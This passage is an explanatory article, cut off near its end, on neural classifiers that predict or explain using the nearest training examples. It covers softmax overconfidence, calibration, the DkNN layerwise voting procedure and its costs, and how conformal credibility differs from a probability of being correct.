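# Neural classifiers that decide or explain by nearest training examples: deep k-nearest neighbors and deep weighted averaging

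## Background: representations, softmax outputs and nearest-neighbor voting

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. In nearly all neural classifiers, the final step turns a score for each class into a probability, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The training examples play no direct part in that step. Some researchers have built classifiers that look up the training examples that the network processes most similarly to the new input, and use their labels to make, check or explain the decision.

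This line of work began with two designs. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find the closest training examples at every layer of a trained network and predict from their labels. In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) train a network to predict using a distance-weighted sum of training labels. The main question about both is what the neighbors at each layer show about a decision and what they leave out.

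### Layers and representations

A deep network is a chain of functions called layers. With $l$ layers, numbered from 0, it computes

$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x))\dots)$$

Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs using learned weights, then typically applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations, one for each of its units or "neurons", and the vector of these activations is the layer's representation of the input. A photograph has many representations, one per layer. These can be large, and the first layers of the networks that Papernot and McDaniel used have tens of thousands of activations.

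The network learns these representations during training. An algorithm runs labeled examples through the network, measures the error of the output with a loss function, and adjusts the weights of all layers to reduce it. In a network for recognizing objects, the early layers usually respond to shapes and colors, later layers to parts of objects, and the last layer to the class. Two photographs of pandas can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar vectors in a late layer. Neighbor methods depend on this because they measure similarity in a space that training has shaped for the task.

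### The softmax head

The usual last step is the softmax head. It multiplies the final representation by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class, which gives one score $h_k$ for each class $k$ (the scores are also known as logits). It then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$P(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} \exp(h_j)}$$

Here $c$ is the number of classes. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest probability, 0.67, is the softmax confidence.

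Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −98, −99 and −100 yield exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities therefore can't show that no class fits, even if the network gives every class a low score. The exponential also magnifies gaps between scores. If the scores 2, 1 and 0 are multiplied by five, the softmax confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.99, although the order of the classes stays the same.

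### High confidence on meaningless inputs

Softmax confidence can therefore be high on inputs that belong to no class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had a mean softmax confidence of 91% on images of random noise. That figure is badly misleading at face value, but confidence on real digits tended to be higher still, so ranking the inputs by confidence separated digits from noise fairly well, with a score of 90 where chance would give 50.

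Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence comes partly from the architecture. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region. The gap between the top score and the others then grows in proportion to the factor, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes share the same linear part within a region. Dividing all scores by a constant does not help, because the gap still grows without limit.

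It is less clear how far this applies in practice. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale a photograph indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) warns against generalizing from two-dimensional pictures of this effect. According to the paper, softmax confidence in a deep network depends on how strongly the input activates the learned features and how familiar their combination is, so many unusual inputs get low confidence.

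Results on a larger network are similarly mixed. In *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), the image classifier Inception-v4, which chooses among 1,000 classes, gave random noise an average top probability of only about 8%. Yet it put seven of eleven abstract paintings into classes such as "Ant", "Poncho" and "Spider Web" with a probability above 50%. Noise seems to be easier to handle than structured inputs that belong to none of the classes, which a deployed system is also more likely to receive.

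Even a low softmax confidence is hard to read. Papernot and McDaniel point out that a network may split its probability evenly between two classes for at least two reasons: the input may be truly ambiguous, or it may resemble nothing in the training data. The two cases call for different responses, and a single probability cannot tell them apart. A list of neighbors might, because ambiguity should produce close neighbors with mixed labels and unfamiliarity should produce neighbors that are all far away. (A plain count of labels discards the distances, so not every neighbor method can use this difference.)

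### Probability calibration

Softmax confidence can also be wrong on perfectly ordinary inputs. Probability calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: if the classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

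$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same image data. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In one of their training runs, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

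Temperature scaling often corrects miscalibrated confidence by dividing all scores by one constant, fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

The 2017 finding no longer holds for every network. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image models with three older ones and found that the newer ones tend to be underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes neural networks as significantly miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. Six image models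 are too few to refute that general claim, but they show that whether a network is overconfident or underconfident depends on the model.

Good calibration also describes only a classifier's average behavior on a particular kind of data. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted the test images, the standard corrections left EVA, another of the newer models, worse calibrated than it was without them. A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary photographs can therefore still assign 90% probability to a class when the image is noise.

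### Classification by nearest neighbors

The k-nearest-neighbor method (k-NN) is much older than deep learning and needs no training in the usual sense. It stores all labeled examples. For a new input $x$ it measures the distance to every stored example, takes the $k$ closest, and predicts the most common label among them:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest examples and the sum counts those with label $c$. A small $k$ makes the vote sensitive to a single odd or mislabeled example. A large $k$ brings in examples that are no longer very similar.

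Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed the method in 1951. Its best-known theoretical support came in 1967, when Thomas Cover and Peter Hart compared it with the best classifier possible. Suppose there are two classes, and an input at a given point belongs to class 1 with probability $\eta$. As the number of stored examples grows, the nearest one ends up arbitrarily close to the input, so its label is in effect a second draw with the same $\eta$. The two draws disagree with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. Averaging over all inputs gives

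$$R^* \le R_{NN} \le 2R^*(1 - R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach and $R_{NN}$ is the error rate of the single-neighbor rule with unlimited data. If the best possible classifier errs 10% of the time, copying the label of the nearest example errs at most 18% of the time.

Everything hangs on what "nearest" means. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors, $\|u - v\|$. Cosine similarity compares only their directions:

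$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest neighbors. The vector (1, 1) is one unit from (1, 0) and almost thirteen units from (10, 10), so (1, 0) is nearer by Euclidean distance. But (10, 10) is nearer by cosine similarity, because it points in the same direction as (1, 1). Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity, and Card and colleagues use Euclidean distance.

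Neither measure works well on raw inputs with many dimensions. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Splitting each dimension in half produces $2^{784}$ cells, while the standard collection of such digits has 60,000 training images. Real digits occupy only a thin part of that space, so the cell count exaggerates the problem. Still, Cover and Hart's argument requires a neighbor very close to the input, and a finite dataset may not contain one. Pixel distance also reflects meaning poorly, because moving a digit a few pixels sideways can put it further from its original than from a different digit. Card and colleagues cite this failure of proximity in high dimensions as the reason to have a network map the inputs into a smaller space and measure distance there.

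### Explaining a network by similar cases

The idea of using a network's own representations to find similar cases dates from 1999, when Rich Caruana and colleagues used it to explain the predictions of a network with one hidden layer. The network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. To explain a prediction, they computed the Euclidean distance between the patient's vector of hidden-layer activations and those of all training patients, then retrieved the closest patients. A doctor could then look at past patients whom the network had processed similarly. Keane and Kenny recount this work in their 2019 survey, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, and note that Caruana's paper contains no detailed results or user trials.

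In the same year, a group in South Korea developed a similar method that ran k-NN on the original input features, weighted by how much each one mattered to the network. The group estimated these weights by, for instance, setting a feature to zero and recording how far the prediction moved. A person can understand the resulting comparisons because they use features such as age or blood pressure. Hidden-layer distances are not readable in this way, but they capture combinations of features that no single set of weights can express.

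Keane and Kenny also describe an explanation of this kind for a network that misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training examples were images that look like a 6 but are labeled 0, so the training data is the likely source of the mistake. The example is persuasive, but it is only one example. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether showing cases helps people understand a model.

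### Replacing, checking and illustrating

Researchers have put neighbors to three different uses, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

A deep weighted averaging classifier replaces the softmax head with a weighted sum of training labels, which serves as the prediction. A full list of the weights therefore completely explains the last step, but it doesn't explain why the network placed the examples where it did, as Card and colleagues acknowledge.

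Neighbors can also be used to check a network trained with an ordinary softmax head. If the head predicts "panda" and most of the neighbors are school buses, something is wrong. Deep k-nearest neighbors builds on this idea. It uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to judge how unusual a given amount of disagreement is, by comparing it with held-out examples. It also makes its own prediction from the neighbors' votes, so it can replace the softmax head entirely.

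The third use is illustration, as in Caruana's work, where the network decides as usual and the neighbors are shown afterwards as an explanation. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe the standard method for language models, which is to store the representation of every training example, retrieve those closest to the new input, and report what share of them carry the predicted label. Sun and colleagues write that such methods treat the retrieved neighbors as the examples that contributed most to the prediction. That claim is stronger than the procedure can support, because the procedure measures similarity and doesn't test whether the prediction would change without those examples.

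The softmax head applies its weights to the representation without using the neighbors, so it can classify an input as "dog" even when eight of the input's ten nearest training examples are cats. Card and colleagues therefore call inspecting the neighbors only an approximation for a network of this type. Even if a classifier that predicts from neighbors shares every layer below the last with a softmax network, its high accuracy is not evidence that a neighbor list faithfully explains the softmax network.

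## Collecting neighbor votes at every layer: the deep k-nearest-neighbor procedure

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbors (DkNN) changes how a conventionally trained network classifies new inputs, without changing its weights. For each candidate label, DkNN computes a nonconformity score, which is the number of neighbors across all layers that have a different label.

### Storing and searching the representations

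DkNN first runs every training example through the network and stores each layer's activations with the example's label, which gives one searchable collection per layer. A new input also produces one vector per layer. For each vector, DkNN finds the $k$ stored vectors from the same layer with the highest cosine similarity to it. With $l$ layers, this gives $l \times k$ neighbors, as Papernot and Frosst explain in *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019). A training example that is among the $k$ nearest at several layers counts once for each of those layers.

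Comparing the new vector with every stored one can be slow, so Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function gives each vector a short code, and a locality-sensitive one tends to give similar vectors the same code. The simplest version for cosine similarity draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector lies on. If the angle between two vectors is $\theta$, a random plane leaves them on the same side with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. With $b$ planes, the two codes match completely with probability

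$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^b$$

With 16 planes, two vectors 18 degrees apart get the same code about 19% of the time, and two vectors at right angles about 0.0015% of the time. A single table would therefore miss most close neighbors, so the search uses several tables with different random planes and collects every stored vector that matches the new one in at least one table. With 20 tables, the chance of finding the vector at 18 degrees rises to 98%, while the chance for the one at right angles is still only 0.03%. The search then computes exact similarities only for this short list of candidates.

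Papernot and McDaniel use a more refined scheme by Alexandr Andoni and colleagues that relies on the same principle. The search can still miss a true neighbor, and a more distant example then takes its place in the vote. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied DkNN to text in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* and avoided this problem by using a k-d tree, an index that is slower but returns the exact neighbors.

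### Counting the labels that disagree

Let $N_\lambda(x)$ be the set of $k$ neighbors of input $x$ at layer $\lambda$, with the layers numbered from 1 to $l$, and let $y_i$ be the label of training example $i$. The nonconformity of $x$ with a candidate label $j$ is

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \bigl|\{\, i \in N_\lambda(x) : y_i \neq j \,\}\bigr|$$

The score is 0 if every neighbor at every layer has label $j$, and $lk$ if none does. Suppose a network has three layers, $k$ is 5, and the neighbors of a photograph have the following labels:

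| Layer | Neighbor labels | Not cat | Not dog | Not truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cat, 2 dog, 1 truck | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 cat, 1 dog | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 cat | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nonconformity | | **4** | **12** | **14** |

The training data support "cat" best. Eleven of the 15 neighbors are cats, which gives a conformity score of 73%.

A label's nonconformity is $lk$ minus its number of votes. DkNN converts the nonconformity scores into p-values by comparing them with scores from held-out examples, and predicts the label with the largest p-value. If all labels share the same held-out scores, a label with more votes never gets a smaller p-value, so DkNN predicts the label with the most votes across all layers, ties aside. The *DkNN* documentation page for scio, a Python library from the technology company Thales, likewise describes the basic version as equivalent to counting the neighbors'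 classes.

### Accuracy compared with the original network

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). They used small networks with three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by one fully connected layer, or two for the traffic signs. They chose $k = 75$ by grid search, so the four layers of the MNIST network supply 300 votes per image. To compute the p-values, they used a calibration set of 750 held-out test images for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB.

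| Dataset | Network | DkNN | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | −0.1 |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% | +0.3 |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% | +0.2 |

These differences are too small to show that either method is more accurate. On MNIST, 0.1 percentage points is about nine images. *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin, 2019) used the same network and settings and reported 98.83% accuracy on unaltered digits, slightly below the original figure. Wallace and colleagues tested two architectures on five text tasks and found that the accuracies of DkNN and the softmax head never differed by more than 0.4 points.

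The close accuracies are unsurprising because the late layers of a well-trained network have already grouped most inputs by class. An input's neighbors therefore usually have the label that the network predicts. According to Papernot and Frosst, the two predictions typically differ when the network is wrong or uncertain.

Predicting from neighbors can also sharply reduce accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) introduced CONFIDE, which uses neighbor distances at one layer of a language model. With RoBERTa-base, CONFIDE roughly matched the network's accuracy on most tasks, but on MultiRC, a two-class reading comprehension task, it reached only 43.0%, against 74.7% for the network. CONFIDE doesn't count votes, so this is not a direct test of DkNN, but results from small image networks alone can't establish that predicting from neighbors always preserves accuracy.

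The number of neighbors also has to suit the dataset. For a related neighbor score, scio's *Inferring with Confidence* gives the rule of thumb that the number of neighbors should be the number of stored examples raised to the power 0.4. This gives about 82 for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, close to the original 75, but only 9 for CommitmentBank, a language dataset with around 250 training examples. With 75 neighbors, every vote on CommitmentBank would include about 30% of the dataset, and even a perfectly typical input from a class with fewer than 75 examples would have neighbors with other labels.

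### Choosing the layers

The original procedure uses every layer in order to compare each intermediate step with the training data. This is straightforward in a network with four layers, but a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has many nested components that could each count as a layer. RoBERTa-base has 12 main blocks, yet Vellore and Jha found that the best layer for judging grammatical acceptability was number 190 in their indexing, inside one of the last blocks.

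It is also doubtful that using all layers is best. Most of the evidence comes from work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which often uses scores other than neighbor votes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that a single intermediate layer gave at best a marginal and inconsistent improvement over the final one, and therefore combined layers. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) report that combining layers reduced the false positive rate by as much as 13.58%. But more layers are not always better. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) added layers step by step in two medical image models. Detection kept improving in one but eventually got worse in the other.

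The best choice of layers also depends on what is unusual about the input. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the layer with the strongest response varied with the kind of change, and that early layers looked promising for transformed versions of familiar images. For DkNN, Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) report in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to small malicious changes becomes much steeper in deeper layers. The best layers for accurate predictions might therefore differ from those for detecting tampering.

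### Equal weights and a single total

Every layer contributes $k$ votes, however informative it is. Suppose $k = 5$ and the network has three layers. The first two layers each return four dogs and one cat, and the third returns five cats. "Dog" then wins by 8 votes to 7, even though all the neighbors at the layer closest to the decision are cats. Equal weighting can also count the same evidence repeatedly, because adjacent layers of a deep network often have similar representations and may return nearly the same neighbors.

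Adding up the counts across layers also hides which layers disagreed. In the worked example, "cat" has a nonconformity of 4 because of mixed neighbors at the first two layers. An input with only cats at those layers, but one cat and four dogs at the third, would have the same score. The first input starts out ambiguous and ends up firmly among the cats, while the second ends up mostly among dogs. Anyone who wants to know how the network reached its decision needs the count from each layer.

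Font, Jorro-Aragoneses and Alaíz (2025), in *A Framework for Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nearest Neighbors Across Layers*, keep the layers separate. Their first measure, Decision Change, records whether the most common neighbor label changes from one layer to the next. The second, Layer Uncertainty, is the entropy of the labels at each layer:

$$H_\lambda = -\sum_c p_\lambda(c)\,\log p_\lambda(c)$$

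Here $p_\lambda(c)$ is the share of neighbors at layer $\lambda$ with label $c$. Entropy is zero when all labels agree and grows as they become more mixed. In the worked example, the entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.50 to 0, using natural logarithms.

Font and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They then fitted simple models to predict from the two measures whether the network had classified an image correctly. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was only 60.8%. The combined measures ranked a random correct prediction above a random incorrect one 73.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for softmax confidence. On MNIST, the figures were 92.8% and 90.0%.

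The MNIST result is weaker than it looks. Softmax confidence had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (34.0 against 26.8), a measure that focuses on finding the errors. The test portion contained only about 32 errors, so neither difference is very reliable. Font and colleagues also did not compare their measures with DkNN's summed count, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from separating the layers.

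By default, the scio library adds up the counts over all layers, as in the original procedure. The `per_layer` option instead scores each layer separately and then combines the scores, by default by taking their mean. The `per_class` option compares a candidate label only with held-out examples of that class.

### Discarding the distances

DkNN always finds $k$ neighbors, even if nothing in the training data is close to the input. Once it has found them, it ignores how far away they are. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example of what this can hide. A network misclassified an image of a 9. At the first of two hidden layers, all the nearest neighbors were nines, and at the second they were a mixture of nines and fives. Compared with a correctly classified 8, the image was twice as far from its neighbors at the first layer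 and five times as far at the second. A vote count at the first layer would show perfect support for "9" and give no sign that the image was unusual. (This is one pair of images, so it shows only that the problem can occur.)

Huang, Lala and Jha (2024), in *CONFINE*, replaced the count with a ratio of distances at a single layer, and CONFIDE adapts this method to language models. For each candidate label, CONFIDE finds the $k$ nearest stored examples with that label and the $k$ nearest with any other label:

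$$A(x, j) = \frac{\text{mean distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with label } j}{\text{mean distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with other labels}}$$

A low ratio means the input is much closer to class $j$ than to the other classes. Every candidate label gets its own $k$ examples, so common classes cannot displace a rare one from the neighbor list.

The ratio still discards the absolute size of the distances. In one failure that Vellore and Jha show, a question has distances of 0.16 to 0.17 both to its own class and to the other class, so the ratio is about 1. If both distances were five times larger, the ratio would be the same. An ambiguous input can therefore get the same score as an unfamiliar one. The score in scio's *KNN* uses the distance to the $k$-th neighbor and ignores all labels, so it can detect that an input is far from the training data but not that its neighbors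 disagree. *DANCE* (2026) uses the order of the neighbors and scores a label by how far down the list it first appears. This distinguishes a label that belongs to the nearest neighbor from one that first appears at the fiftieth, but like the ratio, it ignores how far away those neighbors are.

Cosine and Euclidean distance can pick out different neighbors, but *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) points out that they give the same ranking if every vector has length 1. The rankings match because $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$ for such vectors. By default, scio's DkNN uses Euclidean distance without normalization, so it does not exactly reproduce the original method.

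### Given labels or predicted labels

Papernot and McDaniel store the labels that came with the training data, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe DkNN as storing the network's own predictions. The stored labels differ only for examples where the network's prediction doesn't match the training label, which include hard cases and mislabeled examples.

A vote with given labels measures how well the training data support a decision, while a vote with predicted labels measures whether the network treats similar inputs consistently. Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, and the nearest neighbors are cats that it also misclassifies as dogs. The neighbors' given labels would contradict the prediction, but their predicted labels would support it and hide the error. Given labels are therefore better for checking a decision against the data, although labeling errors in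 the dataset also affect the vote.

CONFIDE avoids the choice by storing only the training examples that the network classified correctly. This filter removes noise, but it also removes examples that could reveal a weakness, and it discards the largest share of examples from the classes that the network classifies least accurately. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the small model BERT-tiny answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 test questions whose correct answer was "false". If it did as badly on its training data, the filter would discard almost three quarters of the "false" class.

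### Memory and search time

DkNN has to keep a representation of every training example at every layer, whereas an ordinary classifier doesn't need its training data after training. The layers of the MNIST network produce 15,882 activations per image, 12,544 of them in the first layer. At four bytes per activation, storing them for all 60,000 training images takes 3.8 gigabytes, about 80 times as much as the images themselves.

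The storage needed for a transformer depends on how much of each layer is kept. RoBERTa-large has 24 blocks with 1,024 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Vellore and Jha list 392,000 training examples for MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping one token's vector per block to represent the whole text would take 98 kilobytes per example, or 39 gigabytes for the whole training set. Keeping all 512 token positions would take almost 20 terabytes. For a larger language model with 80 blocks and 8,192 activations per token, even one vector per block would take about one terabyte.

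Search time varies just as much. With one vector per block, an exact search takes about 10 billion multiplications per input. This adds relatively little arithmetic, since RoBERTa-large needs more than 150 billion to process a text of 512 tokens. With all token positions, the search takes about 5 trillion, roughly 30 times as many as the network. Even with a single layer, Vellore and Jha exceeded their GPU memory on the longest texts when they stored all token positions of RoBERTa-large and computed all distances. Font and colleagues also name the search as a key limitation of their method.

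Approximate search can handle very large collections. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that searched more than a billion images, though it averaged the neighbors' softmax outputs instead of counting their labels. CONFINE and CONFIDE save memory by using only one layer, but they lose the comparison between layers.

In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) still use many layers but replace the neighbor search with clusters. They note that a modern network's activations easily exceed a million dimensions, so storing them for a million training images would take four terabytes. Their method compresses each layer's activations, groups them into clusters and records which classes each cluster tends to contain. It needs much less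 computation at prediction time, but it compares an input with clusters, so it cannot show individual training examples as evidence.

All these methods need access to the network's internal activations. Vellore and Jha point out that most commercial language models do not provide this access through their public interfaces. Users of such a model can search for neighbors in any embeddings the provider exports, but they can't track how the neighbors change from layer to layer.

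## Turning votes into a credibility score, and how it compares with softmax confidence

A nonconformity score of 4 out of 15 means little on its own. It would be alarming for a network whose inputs almost always have unanimous neighbors, but ordinary for one whose early layers mix the classes. DkNN therefore uses conformal prediction to compare each score with the scores of held-out examples. The result, called credibility, runs from 0 to 1 like softmax confidence and is easily mistaken for the probability that the prediction is correct.

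### From calibration scores to p-values

Conformal prediction dates from the late 1990s. Its original form required training a new model for every new input, according to *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025). In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues removed this requirement with the inductive version, which trains one model and sets some labeled examples aside as a calibration set. DkNN uses this version.

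DkNN first computes the nonconformity of each calibration example with its true label, which gives $n$ scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$. These examples must be held out from the training data. A training example would be its own nearest neighbor at every layer, and the network has already fitted its label, so its score would be misleadingly low and new inputs would seem unusually nonconforming by comparison.

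For a new input $x$, DkNN then takes each candidate label $j$ and finds the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as $\alpha(x, j)$:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha(x, j)\}|}{n}$$

This share is the label's p-value. A small one means that few held-out examples fit their true labels as badly as $x$ fits $j$.

Suppose the calibration set has ten examples, with scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. The photograph in the earlier example had nonconformity 4 with "cat", 12 with "dog" and 14 with "truck":

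| Label | Nonconformity | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 5, 8, 12 | 0.3 | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 |
| dog | 12 | 12 | 0.1 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |
| truck | 14 | none | 0 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

The coverage proof below explains the correction. DkNN predicts "cat", the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value, 0.3, is the credibility. It is low even though all five neighbors at the last layer were cats, because seven of the ten calibration examples had fewer dissenting neighbors in total across the three layers. The conformal confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, which gives 0.9. Card and colleagues credit both measures to Craig Saunders, Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vovk, who described them in 1999.

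Conformal prediction can also return the set of all labels whose p-values exceed $\varepsilon$, the error rate the user will tolerate. With the corrected values, the prediction set is {cat, dog} at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, {cat} at 0.2, and empty at 0.4. Credibility is the error rate at which the last label drops out, and one minus the conformal confidence is the rate at which the second-to-last does. With only ten calibration examples, no corrected p-value can be smaller than 1/11, so at a strict error rate such as $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the set always contains all three labels.

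Conformal confidence is nearly always high in DkNN because the runner-up label can't have more than half of the $lk$ votes, so its nonconformity is at least $lk/2$. In the example, that is at least 8, and only two calibration scores are that high, so the conformal confidence can't fall below 0.8. Papernot and McDaniel measured high conformal confidence on a large majority of inputs, and they concentrate on credibility instead.

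### The coverage guarantee

The corrected p-value counts the new input among the scores with which it is compared:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha(x, j)\}|}{n + 1}$$

With this form, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. Because the network and the stored training examples are already fixed, the $n + 1$ nonconformity scores computed with the true labels are exchangeable too.

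Let $m$ be $\varepsilon(n+1)$ rounded down. Call a score extreme if at most $m$ of the $n + 1$ scores, itself included, are at least as high. At most $m$ scores can be extreme, because all of them are at least as high as the lowest extreme score. The prediction set omits the true label exactly when the new input's score is extreme. By exchangeability, the new input is no more likely than any other to have an extreme score, so the set omits the true label with probability at most $m/(n+1)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

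A similar argument works for some nearest-neighbor scores without a separate calibration set. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the score of each of $N$ stored points is its distance to the nearest other stored point. Adding a new point can only shorten these distances, so the new point's distance to its nearest stored point can safely be compared with the original distances. It is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of them with probability at least $k/(N+1)$.

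The DkNN formula and the one from Card and colleagues both leave out the "+1", so the chance of omitting the true label can exceed $\varepsilon$ by up to $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. With the 750 calibration examples that Papernot and McDaniel used for digits, the excess is at most 0.13 percentage points, which hardly matters. With ten examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance can reach 2/11, or about 18%.

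The proof of valid coverage holds for any nonconformity score, even a random number attached to each input, though a poor score produces large and useless sets. Correct coverage therefore doesn't show that the neighbors are informative. Card and colleagues' own test on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, illustrates this. They compared a softmax classifier scored by its predicted probabilities with a DWAC scored in two ways, by probabilities and by the summed weights of the training examples. All three were close to the expected coverage for every error rate from 0 to 0.2. The softmax and DWAC probability scores gave almost identical results, while the weight-based score gave slightly more sets with several labels and slightly more empty ones.

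### Why credibility is not a probability of being right

Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is never smaller than the true label's p-value. The true label's p-value is at or below a threshold $t$ for at most about a share $t$ of ordinary inputs. The same must hold for credibility:

$$P(\text{credibility} \le t) \le P(p_{\text{true}} \le t) \lesssim t$$

Rejecting every prediction with a credibility of 0.1 or less therefore discards at most about 10% of ordinary inputs, whatever the classifier's accuracy. A credibility of 0.3 means that about 30% of held-out digits fit their true labels at least as badly as this digit fits its predicted label, not that the prediction has a 30% chance of being correct. Since DkNN classifies 99.1% of the MNIST test digits correctly, it must be right about nearly all digits that fit this badly.

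Ties complicate this. DkNN's scores are whole numbers, and if many calibration examples have unanimous neighbors, they all score 0. A new input with unanimous neighbors then gets a p-value of exactly 1. In the example, three of the ten calibration examples score 0, so about 30% of similar inputs would have a credibility of 1. If $\tau$ is the chance that two scores drawn at random are equal, the average p-value of the true label is

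$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

In the example, $\tau$ is 0.18, so the average credibility is 0.59. For it to match an accuracy of 99.1%, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.98, so nearly all digits would need the same score. A close match between credibility and accuracy would then mostly reflect how often the votes are tied.

Conformal confidence can be misread in a similar way. When a prediction is wrong, the true label's p-value is at most the second-largest one, so the conformal guarantee implies that at most 8% of *all* inputs can be misclassified with a conformal confidence of 0.92 or more. If only ten inputs in a hundred had confidence that high, eight of those ten could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The guarantee therefore doesn't support Papernot and McDaniel's description of the second-largest p-value as the probability that some other label is the true one, or Card and colleagues'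 expectation that 92% of predictions with a conformal confidence of 0.92 will be correct.

### The original reliability diagrams

There is no reason to expect credibility to match accuracy on ordinary inputs to an accurate network, but Papernot and McDaniel tested it as if it should. They sorted test predictions into bins by credibility, plotted the accuracy in each bin, and did the same for softmax confidence. In the ideal diagram, the bars follow the diagonal, so predictions with a credibility around 0.3 are right about 30% of the time.

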